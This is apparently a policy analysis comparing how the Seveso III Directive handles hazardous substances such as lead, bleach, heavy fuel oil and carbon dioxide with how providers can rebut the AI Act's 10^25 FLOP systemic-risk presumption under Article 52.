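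The most serious gap is the physical form. The Seveso Expert Group confirmed that Annex I generally does not distinguish between a powder and other forms of the same substance. If a factory ground the pellets into powder, the exclusion would cover the powder too, even though powder dissolves much faster and can drift in smoke. The government could try to limit its notification to pellets above a certain size, but it is unclear whether Article 4 allows this, because the article refers to "a particular dangerous substance". Legislators could certainly write an exclusion that narrowly, since Annex I already lists some nickel compounds only "in inhalable powder form".

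A basin that catches firewater cannot support an exclusion because it is a feature of the site, although it would deal with most of the danger at the depot and a sensible inspector would ask for one. An EU-wide packaging rule could support an exclusion if the packaging kept water out during a fire. Without such a rule, the substance probably does not qualify for exclusion unless the government can show that the pellets would release too little in any fire to matter, even in the smallest vulnerable lake.

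### The record since 2012

The public record contains no notification, completed assessment, legislative proposal or exclusion under Article 4. This is much better evidence that the later steps have not happened than that the earlier ones have not, because only the later steps have to happen in public.

| Step | Would it leave a public trace? | What the published record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Notification by a member state | Not necessarily | None |
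| Assessment by the Commission | Not necessarily | None for a particular substance, only the 2014 study of methods |
| Legislative proposal | Yes | None |
| Exclusion | Yes, as new legislation | None |

The evidence is firmest on exclusions, because excluding a substance takes a new law and there is no sign of one. The European Commission's September 2025 implementation report cites Seveso III without any amending act, although it cites the industrial emissions directive with its 2024 amending act. Seveso III is also absent from the title of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which names directives on waste, industrial emissions and medium-sized combustion plants. That proposal, meant to reduce administrative burden, belongs to a more recent environmental simplification package that would have been a natural place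 for an exclusion.

The obvious place to look for notifications and assessments is the Commission's regular reports on the directive. Article 29 requires the Commission to report every four years, "taking into account the implementation of Article 4". The Commission has published two reports, in 2021 for 2015 to 2018 and in 2025 for 2019 to 2022, and neither mentions Article 4.

This omission deserves some weight, because the Commission had a legal duty to consider the subject. But it may simply reflect how the reports were compiled. The European Commission relied mainly on member states' submissions in a standard format, which concentrated on known problem areas such as emergency plans, inspections and public information. Member states send Article 4 notifications to the Commission separately. The reports also stop at the end of 2022, so they would not cover any later notifications.

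The Seveso Expert Group's 2018 questions and answers also support this view, though more weakly. The document collects conclusions from the group's meetings and has sections on scope, definitions, notification of sites, land-use planning, prohibition of use and several annexes, but none on Article 4. However, the group limited the document to general points and left out the situations of individual countries and companies, so it might have omitted one government's notification of one substance anyway.

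Such a notification is more likely to appear in the minutes of the group's meetings, but the published set is incomplete. EPSC's *EU Activity Seveso*, a page kept by an industry safety association that attends the meetings, lists eight between January 2017 and February 2025. Minutes are available for six of them. The June 2022 minutes are missing, and the page describes the February 2025 minutes as still to come. A count of zero based on the implementation reports, the questions and answers and the legislation would miss a notification that governments discussed only at one of these meetings, or one that a government sent to the Commission and later withdrew.

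## Four substances the hazard categories fitted badly

There is no public record of Article 4 being used, but Parliament and the Council can also correct a mismatch between a substance's classification and its accident risk by giving it its own entry in Annex I. In 2012 they did this for heavy fuel oil and dilute bleach, setting higher qualifying quantities for both. Solid lead came into scope in September 2025 without such an entry. Carbon dioxide has the opposite problem, because a large release can kill people but no Seveso hazard category covers the gas.

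| Substance | Lower / upper tier from classification alone (tonnes) | Lower / upper tier that applies (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fuel oil | 200 / 500 | 2,500 / 25,000 |
| Dilute bleach | 100 / 200 | 200 / 500 |
| Solid lead, 1 mm or larger | 100 / 200 since September 2025, none before | 100 / 200 |
| Carbon dioxide | None | None |

### Heavy fuel oil

Heavy fuel oil is the thick residue left after a refinery removes petrol, kerosene and diesel from crude oil. Ships, power stations and cement works burn it. In its 2010 impact assessment, the European Commission assumed that the oil might fall into the aquatic chronic 2 category under CLP, where duties begin at 200 tonnes. The Commission could not estimate how many sites this would bring into scope, but expected them to include some power plants and cement producers.

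Entry 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) instead lists heavy fuel oil with the petroleum products. A power station with 2,000 tonnes in its tank would have held four times the upper-tier threshold for chronic 2, but under entry 34 it is below even the lower-tier threshold. The Commission had predicted that the higher thresholds would bring in almost no new sites, because most storage sites hold less.

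There is a good case for treating the fuels alike, because it would be odd to regulate 200 tonnes of heavy fuel oil as strictly as 2,500 tonnes of petrol, which catches fire far more easily. But heavy fuel oil can do great damage in water. The tanker *Erika* spilled about 20,000 tonnes of it off Brittany in 1999, so no government could have argued that a major accident was "impossible in practice". Raising the threshold had the same effect for most sites as excluding heavy fuel oil, and nobody had to prove that it was harmless.

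### Sodium hypochlorite

The old classification of sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, exempted solutions below 25%. CLP dropped the exemption, and as a result much weaker solutions became subject to thresholds of 100 and 200 tonnes. The European Commission cited an industry survey estimating that this would newly cover up to about 200 sites, or more, including warehouses and a significant number of small businesses. The Commission estimated the cost at about €3.8 million a year, of which operators would pay €3.5 million.

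A cost of €3.5 million for 200 sites is €17,500 per site, exactly halfway between the Commission's unit costs for a lower-tier and an upper-tier site. The number of sites is the less reliable figure, because it came from the industry that wanted relief. Even if that number was right, bleach would have increased the number of establishments then covered by only about 2%.

Parliament and the Council dropped the derogations that might have dealt with bleach, which probably explains why it ended up with an entry of its own. Entry 41 sets quantities of 200 and 500 tonnes for a sodium hypochlorite mixture on four conditions:

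- its classification is aquatic acute 1;
- it contains less than 5% active chlorine;
- it falls in no other hazard category in Part 1;
- without the sodium hypochlorite, it would not be aquatic acute 1.

The last condition excludes products that are toxic to aquatic life because of another ingredient. The Commission had also considered relief for packages with inner containers of up to 5 litres, but entry 41 depends on the product's composition, not the size of its container. Household bleach is usually weak enough to qualify, but the stronger solutions that water companies buy are not.

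A warehouse with 250 tonnes of qualifying bleach is now lower-tier instead of upper-tier, and one with 150 tonnes is out of scope if it holds nothing else that counts. If it also holds 30 tonnes of another substance that is very toxic to aquatic life, the summation rule gives

150/200 + 30/100 = 1.05

and the warehouse is lower-tier after all. Had legislators excluded bleach outright, only the 30 tonnes would count.

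In the familiar serious accident with bleach, somebody pumps it into a tank of acid and the mixture gives off chlorine gas, a danger that the aquatic category did not reflect.

### How lead came to be classified

Lead metal was officially classified as harmful to human reproduction, a hazard that Annex I does not cover. Denmark then proposed to classify it as very toxic to aquatic life, whether in powder or larger pieces. The proposal went to the Committee for Risk Assessment of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which advises the Commission on classification. ECHA's *Response to comments document (RCOM)* (2018) contains the argument that followed.

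Industry groups objected on scientific and economic grounds. The International Lead Association argued that Denmark had neglected laboratory evidence on how little lead dissolves from larger pieces, and that lead in that form should have no aquatic classification. WVMetalle, a German metals association, complained that Seveso and transport rules would impose costs that the properties of lead did not justify, especially for solid alloy parts. Austria's non-ferrous metals association said recyclers might need new permits and have to comply with Seveso. It said they could stop accepting scrap with traces of lead, although making metal from scrap can save up to 95% of the energy.

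Denmark replied that "a substance will not become more or less toxic because of socio-economic interests". The committee agreed that socio-economic questions were outside its mandate. It added that companies could test their alloys, and that some might turn out not to need classification.

The committee doubted that lead powder and solid lead were really separate. People melt lead at home to cast bullets and fishing weights, and industry and dentists use lead film only 25 micrometres thick, which wears into fragments. The committee stated that a milligram of this film has more surface area than a milligram of powder with grains of about 75 micrometres. The two areas are in fact about equal. For equal weights, the surface area of a thin film is proportional to 2 divided by its thickness and that of a sphere to 6 divided by its diameter, and 2/25 equals 6/75. Equal surface area is still enough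 to show that some "solid" lead behaves like powder.

Germany supported the Danish proposal with evidence of sea eagles poisoned by bullet fragments in the remains of shot animals. Like the home casting and the dental film, the poisonings are a good reason to call lead hazardous, but they have little to do with a fire or spill at a metal warehouse. The committee was right that its job was to describe a hazard, but under Seveso the new category then applied automatically.

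### Delegated Regulation 2024/197

The Commission at first classified only lead powder for aquatic toxicity, and later asked the committee to look at lead again. In September 2021 the committee offered several options, some with one entry for all lead and others with two. The Commission chose two because "massive" lead (pieces of 1 millimetre or more) dissolves less in water than powder, so the standard calculation gives it a less severe classification. Recital 4 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.10.2023 amending Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008* (2023), which became Delegated Regulation 2024/197, gives this reason.

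For pure lead, the distinction between powder and massive forms makes no difference under Seveso. Powder is classified in both acute 1 and chronic 1, and massive lead only in chronic 1, but Annex I puts these two categories in the same row, with quantities of 100 and 200 tonnes. *Modifications introduites par l’ATP 21 du CLP* (Troise, 2024), an analysis for the French authorities, reviewed the 24 existing classifications that the regulation updated and found that massive lead was the only substance that newly entered Seveso.

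The distinction matters a great deal for alloys, which CLP treats as mixtures. Very toxic substances have a multiplier, the M-factor, that makes small amounts count for more. A mixture is in chronic 1 if

M × concentration ≥ 25%

and in chronic 2 at a tenth of that concentration. The chronic M-factor is 10 for massive lead and 100 for powder.

| Lead content at which an alloy enters | With M = 10 (massive) | With M = 100 (powder) |
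|---|---|---|
| Chronic 1 (100 / 200 tonnes) | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Chronic 2 (200 / 500 tonnes) | 0.25% | 0.025% |

According to the Austrian association, most aluminium scrap contains more than 0.025% lead. A single entry with the powder's M-factor could therefore have brought most aluminium scrap under Seveso, while the separate entry excludes scrap with less than 0.25% lead. The Commission thus gave the metals industry considerable relief, though on grounds of solubility.

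### Ingots, alloys and scrap

A merchant with 150 tonnes of lead ingots was outside the directive in August 2025 and a lower-tier operator in September. Alloys can produce stranger results, because the full weight of the alloy counts, as European Aluminium's *Guidance Note on Lead Environmental Classification* (2024) warns. Take three sites with nothing else on them that the directive covers:

| Stock | Lead in it | Seveso status |
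|---|---|---|
| 90 tonnes of pure lead ingots | 90 tonnes | Out of scope |
| 300 tonnes of alloy with 0.3% lead | 0.9 tonnes | Lower tier |
| 250 tonnes of alloy with 3% lead | 7.5 tonnes | Upper tier |

The site with the most lead is the only one without duties. It is hard to defend this as a ranking of accident risk.

Companies can get a milder classification for an alloy by testing it. In the transformation/dissolution protocol, a laboratory puts the metal in water and measures how many ions it releases and how quickly. If the alloy releases little lead, the result can replace the calculation from concentration. The result is more relevant to a spill than the percentage is, but the test still measures solubility, and the company has to repeat it for each alloy. Testing can't change the classification of pure lead, which the regulation has fixed.

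Much scrap is legally waste, and European Aluminium stresses that CLP does not apply to waste. Seveso can still cover this scrap, because note 5 to Annex I requires an operator to provisionally assign waste to the closest category if it has, or is likely to have, "equivalent properties in terms of major-accident potential" under the conditions at the site. Ineris' *Prise en compte des déchets dans la détermination du statut Seveso* (2025), a French technical guide to counting waste, has a section on the aquatic categories.

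Under note 5, it seems a scrap dealer could argue that a heap of solid metal has no major-accident potential comparable to that of other substances in chronic 1. The ingot merchant can't make that argument, because the same metal as a finished product has to be counted whatever its accident potential. An authority might answer the dealer that the closest category for lead scrap is obviously the one for lead, and it is unclear from the note which of them would be right.

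Reclassification did not change the status of every lead site. An inspection report on Géorisques, a French government website on industrial and natural risks, shows that the authorities had already recorded a battery recycling plant at Escaudœuvres as upper-tier in May 2021, because its stock exceeded the threshold for the most severe aquatic category. The sites newly covered by the directive are more likely to be businesses that handle only solid metal.

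### What has followed since 2024

France raised the problem of lead in the Seveso Expert Group four weeks after Troise's analysis, at a meeting in Mons, Belgium, that EPSC dates to 11 April 2024. The group met again in Warsaw in February 2025, and the new classification took effect on 1 September without a change to Annex I. The only lead entry in Part 2 of the annex is for lead alkyls, the additives once used in petrol.

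The next set of revisions did not change lead's classification either. *Modifications introduites par l’ATP 23 du CLP* (Duffort, 2026) examines ten revised entries that apply from February 2027, and lead is not among them. One of the ten is tetraphosphorus trisulphide, a highly flammable solid used in matches, which leaves Seveso because its new classification matches none of the categories in Part 1. Its removal required no assessment of accidents and no new law. The weedkiller clopyralid likewise enters Seveso through reclassification alone.

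It is unclear whether any government has asked the Commission to assess massive lead under Article 4. A government that did would have a stronger case than it would for most substances, because lead ingots do not burn, evaporate or flow into drains. But "massive" lead includes pieces as small as 1 millimetre across, and a kilogram of 1-millimetre granules has about 130 times the surface area of a kilogram of lead in 25-kilogram blocks, so the government would also have to show that the granules are safe.

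It would also have to account for fire. Lead melts at 327°C, well below the temperature of a burning building. The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris melted several hundred tonnes of lead roofing and left lead dust in the surrounding streets. Thin sheets over burning timber are much more exposed than ingots stacked on a concrete floor, so the comparison is not decisive, but it does show that the argument cannot rest only on the claim that solid metal stays where it is.

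In the meantime, the authority may decide under Article 12(8), if it gives reasons, that an upper-tier lead site needs no external emergency plan. The European Commission's *The Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) reports that authorities most often do this because an accident would have no effects beyond the site boundary or would pose no risk to health and the environment. A yard full of ingots might well qualify, but its operator would still have to write the safety report on which the authority bases that decision.

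### Carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide is heavier than air, so a large release can spread along the ground and collect in hollows. At a concentration of about 10%, people lose consciousness within minutes. But its CLP classification matches no category in Part 1, so a site can hold any amount of it without becoming a Seveso establishment.

A tank holding 1,000 tonnes of liquid carbon dioxide would release about 535,000 cubic metres of gas if it emptied completely. Mixed with air to a concentration of 10%, the gas would form a cloud of about 5.35 million cubic metres, enough to cover a square kilometre to a depth of five metres. In a real release, wind would thin the cloud, some of the liquid would freeze into dry ice, and the tank might not empty at once. Even so, carbon dioxide could cause what the directive calls a major accident, although it has no qualifying quantity.

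Some national authorities were concerned about carbon dioxide before 2010 because of plans for carbon capture and storage, in which plants separate the gas from their exhaust and inject it underground. The European Commission considered adding carbon dioxide to Annex I but rejected the idea early on. It argued that the technology was too new, that more experience was needed to understand the risks, and that Directive 2009/31/EC already provided a legal framework for geological storage.

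Waiting for experience was reasonable when there was little to regulate. The reference to the storage directive was a weaker argument, since that law mainly covers storing carbon dioxide underground and deals much less with the tanks and terminals that hold it before transport. The Commission also expected a safeguard clause that would let it add carbon dioxide later, but it never got the clause.

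Both of the Commission's main reasons have lost force as carbon capture has grown. The EU's Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024 sets a target of 50 million tonnes of annual injection capacity by 2030, which implies large stocks at ports and plants. There has also been a serious accident, in February 2020, when a carbon dioxide pipeline broke near Satartia, Mississippi, and about 45 people went to hospital. Seveso does not apply to pipelines outside establishments, so the accident is evidence more about the substance than about the sites the directive would cover. The Seveso Expert Group briefly discussed carbon dioxide at its April 2024 meeting.

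Note 5 brings scrap into scope but probably not carbon dioxide, because the note applies to substances that CLP does not cover, such as waste. CLP covers carbon dioxide but gives it no classification that Annex I uses.

### Imposing duties below a qualifying quantity: the German example

Germany is an example of how far stricter national law can reach such sites. According to the European Commission, it had 34% of all Seveso establishments in 2022. It applies the directive through its Major Accidents Ordinance (*Störfall-Verordnung*).

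Section 1 of the ordinance allows the competent authority to impose upper-tier duties, such as the safety report, on the operator of a lower-tier site. It can do this only in individual cases and as far as necessary to prevent major accidents or limit their effects. The authority must justify the extra duties.

This power applies only to establishments that reach the lower-tier quantity. A German authority could use it on a merchant with 150 tonnes of lead ingots beside a drinking-water reservoir, but not on a merchant with 90 tonnes in the same place or a terminal with 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and no other substances that count towards the thresholds, because neither is a lower-tier establishment.

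For those sites the authority must rely on general permit law. Under the Federal Immission Control Act, it can attach safety conditions to an industrial installation's permit and order further measures later. These powers depend on whether the installation needs a permit and which measures the authority can justify at that site, so two similar terminals may have different duties.

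## Rebutting the 10^25 FLOP presumption under the AI Act

Under Article 52(2) of the AI Act, a company whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can argue that this particular model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission must answer with a reasoned decision. By contrast, a merchant with 150 tonnes of lead ingots cannot escape the Seveso III Directive by proving that the ingots are harmless. There is no public record of any AI company making this argument under Article 52(2).

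A provider that rebuts the presumption avoids the systemic-risk duties but must still meet the ordinary ones on documentation and copyright. Rebuttal is more valuable to companies that release their models under a free and open-source licence, because the Act exempts many of them from the documentation rules unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission may also treat these companies' claims with the most caution, because recital 112, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that safeguards may be harder to apply after an open-source release.

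### From notification to decision

Suppose a company plans a general language model and reserves enough chips to train it with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The first three paragraphs of *Article 52* contain the basic procedure. The European Commission's official online text, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, marks changes made by the 2026 amendments to the Act and shows none in this article. The details come from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines.

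1. The company estimates its training compute before the main training run starts.
2. Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold, the company notifies the Commission. It gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate.
3. It may send arguments against classification "with its notification".
4. The Commission assesses them. Before rejecting them, it must send the company a draft of the decision, let it respond and give it access to the file.
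5. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments and gives its reasons.

Neither the Act nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision. Article 52(3) covers only rejection, so the rules on what happens after acceptance come entirely from the guidelines. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) described the guidelines as a draft that the Commission would formally adopt after translation. The Commission's page now offers them in all 24 official languages, still dated 18 July 2025, and there is no sign of a revised version.

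A company whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute. If the total later passes the threshold and the company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the company.

The two-week limit is awkward for a company that wants to rebut the presumption. In the example, notification is due before the model exists, so the company can only offer forecasts as evidence. If training produces a mediocre model, the company gets its best evidence after its arguments are due. It is unclear whether the Commission would consider later benchmark results, because it asks for information available "at the time of notification". It would be strange to ignore them while the case is still open, and a company could at least include them in its response to a draft rejection.

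### What the company has to show

The company has to present "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that its model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", poses no systemic risk. The Act defines none of these phrases.

The Commission explains "exceptionally" by saying that models above the threshold typically pose systemic risks, but some may not. On this reading, a company does not have to prove that its model is unique. But the Commission could cite the word as a reason to reject an argument that applied equally well to most models above the threshold.

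"Due to its specific characteristics" means that the argument has to be about the model. A company presumably cannot succeed by showing that 10^25 FLOP is an outdated threshold, since that would be true of every other model too. A company's small staff or good safety record should not help either, because those are characteristics of the company.

For arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission wants evidence of the capabilities that the model has or will have, including actual or forecast benchmark results. It also "strongly" advises companies to submit:

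- the model's architecture, number of parameters and number of training examples;
- the methods used to select the data and train the model;
- the kinds of input and output it handles;
- the tools it is likely to use, and how much text it can process at once.

A developer can forecast a model's benchmark scores with a scaling analysis, in which it trains smaller versions of the model, measures how their scores rise with compute, and extends the curve to the full size. The relationship between compute and scores is fairly loose. Epoch AI did the reverse, estimating the training compute of several developers' models from their benchmark scores, and was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It wrongly placed Qwen-2.5 72B above the EU threshold, estimating 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A developer working from its own smaller models should do better, but its forecast would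 still have a wide margin of error.

The company also has to guess which benchmarks matter and how far behind the leaders its model has to be. The Act leaves such details to delegated acts, and Article 51 as it stood in July 2026 names no benchmark. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a pool of experts on how to categorise models. Their work informed the guidelines, which set no required score.

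During the assessment, the Commission still considers how far a model's training compute exceeds the threshold, so 2 × 10^25 FLOP should count against a company more than 1.2 × 10^25 would. This fits poorly with a definition based on the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, released in February 2025. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is at twice the threshold but used only about a twenty-third of Grok-3's compute, and the comparison with Grok-3 is more informative about whether the model is near the frontier.

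The Commission does not accept safety mitigations as grounds for a rebuttal, whether the company has already introduced them or only plans to. It reasons that the model still poses systemic risks, which the company has to keep assessing and reducing. The company can use the same mitigations to fulfil its duties after classification. This is sensible, since a company could otherwise promise safeguards and so avoid having the Commission supervise them.

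What counts as a mitigation is less clear. Removing virology papers from the training data is a safeguard, but it also makes the model less capable in virology, and the Commission lists data curation among the evidence about capabilities. A missing capability is easier to defend as a characteristic of the model than trained refusals, which users can sometimes remove by fine-tuning. The developer would still have to show that the model as a whole is less capable than the most advanced models, or that no other systemic risk remains.

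### Duties during and after the assessment

A company cannot postpone its duties by filing arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model first met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the company. Even a company whose arguments are accepted must therefore comply until then, and the Commission could in principle fine it for failing to.

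How much work this takes may depend on whether the decision comes before the model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* article according to which the Act generally exempts testing done before release. The Commission's guidelines, however, treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the main training run and call for risk assessment throughout. If the newspaper is right, a quick acceptance could spare the company most of the work, but if the duties begin with training, the company has to start the work anyway.

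After the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the company has to notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the company learns that the information it submitted was seriously incomplete or wrong. Fine-tuning that raised the model's scores well above the forecast could be such a change. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it keeps its separate power to designate the model.

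The guidelines do not mention whether a company can try again after the Commission rejects its rebuttal. Companies whose models the Commission has designated can request reassessment after six months if they have new reasons, but this right does not extend to a company whose model crossed the threshold and whose rebuttal was rejected. The difference might be deliberate, since a model's training compute never falls, but it looks more like an oversight.

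If the Commission rejects a company's arguments, the company can also challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. EU case law gives parties some scope to ask an institution to reconsider a final decision when substantial new facts emerge, although nobody appears to have tested this under the AI Act. The company cannot get a second review by fine-tuning and renaming the model, because the Commission treats everything that the same provider builds on one main training run as one model. A new training run would produce a new model and lead to a new notification.

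### Capabilities or risk

Article 51(2) presumes high-impact capabilities, but Article 52(2) lets the company disprove systemic risk.

Read literally, Article 52(2) applies to a model that "meets the condition" of having high-impact capabilities. A company would have to accept that its model is among the most advanced and then argue that it poses no systemic risk. A company with a less capable model could not make its most obvious argument, which is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

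The Commission avoids this result in its guidelines by also letting the company dispute that its model has high-impact capabilities. Systemic risk is by definition specific to those capabilities, so a model without them cannot pose it. This reasoning is sound. In its summary of how to contest a classification, the law firm Freshfields mentions only disputing the capabilities.

A company may also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities and dispute the risk, but the Commission gives little guidance on how to succeed. The definition of systemic risk suggests what the company could attack. Besides being specific to high-impact capabilities, the risk must satisfy two conditions:

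- it has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of its reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society;
- it can spread at scale through the value chain, which includes the businesses that build products on the model.

Disproving either condition would be enough. To disprove the first, the provider would have to rule out both reach and harm. To disprove the second, it might point out that only a few customers use the model, but a limit on access resembles a mitigation, and the provider could lift it at any time. A general model that matches the leading models can write code, give scientific advice and produce persuasive text, so it is hard to see how its provider could rule out every systemic risk. This route is more promising for a model that leads only in a harmless area.

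| | Dispute the capabilities | Accept the capabilities, dispute the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Benchmark results, forecasts, technical details | Not specified |
| Standard | Arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption | Arguments that "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk |
| Main obstacle | Compute far above the threshold | Mitigations do not count |
| Best candidate | A general model well behind the leaders | A model that leads only in a harmless field |

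The "manifestly" standard comes from the guidelines and applies only to the first route. EU courts have already ruled on similar wording in the Digital Markets Act.

### A translation model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP

A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that translates documents between European languages and does nothing else well would, at first sight, be a good candidate for rebutting the presumption.

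The developer's better argument is that the model is not general-purpose. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and generates text, speech, images or video. But it makes an exception for models that can only do a narrow set of tasks well, and gives the example of a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The translator was trained with twenty times as much compute, but the Commission's reasoning depends on what a model can do. If the translator is not general-purpose, neither Article 51 nor the ordinary duties on documentation and copyright apply.

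If a developer does not notify the Commission because it believes its model is not general-purpose, and the Commission disagrees, the developer has broken the duty to notify. A cautious developer could notify anyway and argue that the model is not general-purpose or, failing that, that it poses no systemic risk. Nothing in Article 52 appears to prevent this.

Now suppose the translator can also summarise contracts, answer questions and draft letters, which makes it general-purpose. It is far behind the leading models in reasoning and programming but translates better than any of them. The Act does not specify whether a model has to match the leaders overall or one outstanding ability is enough. If the overall level matters, the developer has a strong case on capabilities.

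If one ability is enough, the developer has to argue about risk. Excellent translation could help spread propaganda in many languages, and the European Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), lists disinformation at scale as a systemic risk. But ordinary models already translate well enough for propaganda, so a somewhat better translator adds little danger, and the developer should probably be able to rebut the presumption.

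The result would be different if the model's one outstanding ability were finding flaws in software. Its developer could still argue that the model lags overall, but could hardly deny the risk to public security. If the model could do nothing else, it might not count as general-purpose, and the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.

Real models this narrow and this large are hard to find. Epoch AI searched for audio, biology and game-playing models above 10^25 FLOP and identified none. The closest examples are the video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, which Epoch AI put above the threshold on speculative evidence. The Commission says text-to-video models may be general-purpose, although they typically do less than language models. The developer of a video generator might argue that its model cannot reason or program like the leading models,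 but would have more trouble disputing the risk, because fake footage is an obvious way to spread disinformation.

### A general model that gets older

A hypothetical chatbot is also trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and its provider notifies the Commission in September 2025. The chatbot competes with good models, so the provider files no arguments against the presumption. By December 2026, the chatbot is far behind its competitors.

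The gap in compute gives a rough idea of how quickly this can happen. In its main scenario, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed that the compute used for the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok-3, that gives

4.6 × 10^26 × 4.6 ≈ 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP

for February 2026, about 100 times the chatbot's compute. This is an extrapolation, and better training methods would also affect the gap in capabilities.

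For a new model, the presumption gets easier to rebut as other models advance, because the Commission's questions and answers tie systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". A rival that notifies the Commission of an identical chatbot in December 2026 can compare it with that month's leading models and may well succeed.

The original provider has no clear way to make the same argument. Under Article 52(2), a provider presents its arguments with its notification, and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. The provider could point out that Article 51 uses the present tense, applying to a model that "has" high-impact capabilities. The Commission could reply that the presumption depends on compute, which has not changed. Two companies selling equally capable chatbots could therefore have different duties because one chatbot came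 earlier. Article 52 does not let the original provider apply for declassification, though it could withdraw the chatbot from the market.

The provider of an even older model may have a stronger case. According to EUbusiness, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If this extension covers notification, the provider of a model from 2023 could notify in the summer of 2027 and compare it with the most advanced models of that time. One such model is OpenAI's GPT-4, whose estimated training compute of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is close to that of the invented chatbot. It would be odd if releasing a model before the 2025 cutoff instead of a month after it strengthened the provider's case, and it is unclear whether the Commission would accept this.

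If the threshold stays where it is, "exceptionally" will also become hard to reconcile with "most advanced". Epoch AI counted how many notable models each year used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. The historical median is three, and its main projection for 2030 is 11. GovAI forecasts at least 103 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's counts do not measure capability directly, because models with less compute can match the leaders. But if the number of most advanced models is roughly in line with those counts, most models above the threshold will not be among them, and such cases will no longer be exceptional.

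### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI has named 33 publicly disclosed models, up to mid-2025, that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It thought another 22 were below the threshold but could not confidently rule them out.

The count covers models worldwide, whether or not they are sold in the EU, and includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training at the time. It is therefore not a list of models that the Commission should have classified. Only nine of the 33 estimates have Epoch AI's high-precision label. Six are at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP or below, including two Inflection models at 1.0 × 10^25. The presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, so it does not cover a model at exactly that figure.

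The number is now probably much higher. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months. Many large models released since mid-2025 are missing from the named list, so 33 is better treated as an old minimum for public models than as an estimate for December 2026.

### The information requests of August 2026

Companies could file arguments against the presumption for a year before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so the AI Office's first formal requests for information might contain evidence of rebuttals.

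The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency, especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published summaries of their training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission did not release the full list, according to the Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (虎嗅网, 2026).

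Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, adds that those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. He inferred from the requests that the AI Office expected companies to have checked already whether their models were general-purpose and whether they posed systemic risk.

The extra questions suggest that the AI Office had a working list of systemic-risk providers by late August, from notifications or its own research. They do not show whether any company had filed a rebuttal. A company waiting for a decision on a rebuttal would probably have received the questions anyway, because its duties continued. A company whose rebuttal had succeeded would probably not have received them, but neither would one with a small model.

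The AI Office later sent follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they covered the number of safety incidents, their effects in the EU, the companies' response, and reports that new models are harder to monitor, but did not address classification.

The same newsletter describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. Verification matters for rebuttals because a company could make its model look weak through selective comparisons or careless testing. The *New York Times* reported that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people, although Mätzler notes that the office has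 appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

### What the public record can show

No rebuttal, accepted or rejected, is public. Companies may still have filed some, because they send their arguments to the Commission privately and Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions. A court challenge to a rejection would be public, and none is known, but a company may have accepted a rejection without going to court.

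Under Article 52(6), the Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The article sets no deadline, and the Commission does not appear to have published the list. Its page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list. In August 2026, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, treated OpenAI's Luna and Sol as systemic-risk models because of their size and technical advances. This was AIAL's own judgement, and the paper cited no official classification.

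Even a complete list would contain little information about rebuttals. It would not distinguish models whose providers failed to rebut the presumption from those whose providers never tried, and it would omit models whose providers succeeded. Comparing the list with Epoch AI's count could identify missing models, but a model might also be missing because its provider does not sell it in the EU, has failed to notify the Commission, or has persuaded the Commission to keep it confidential.

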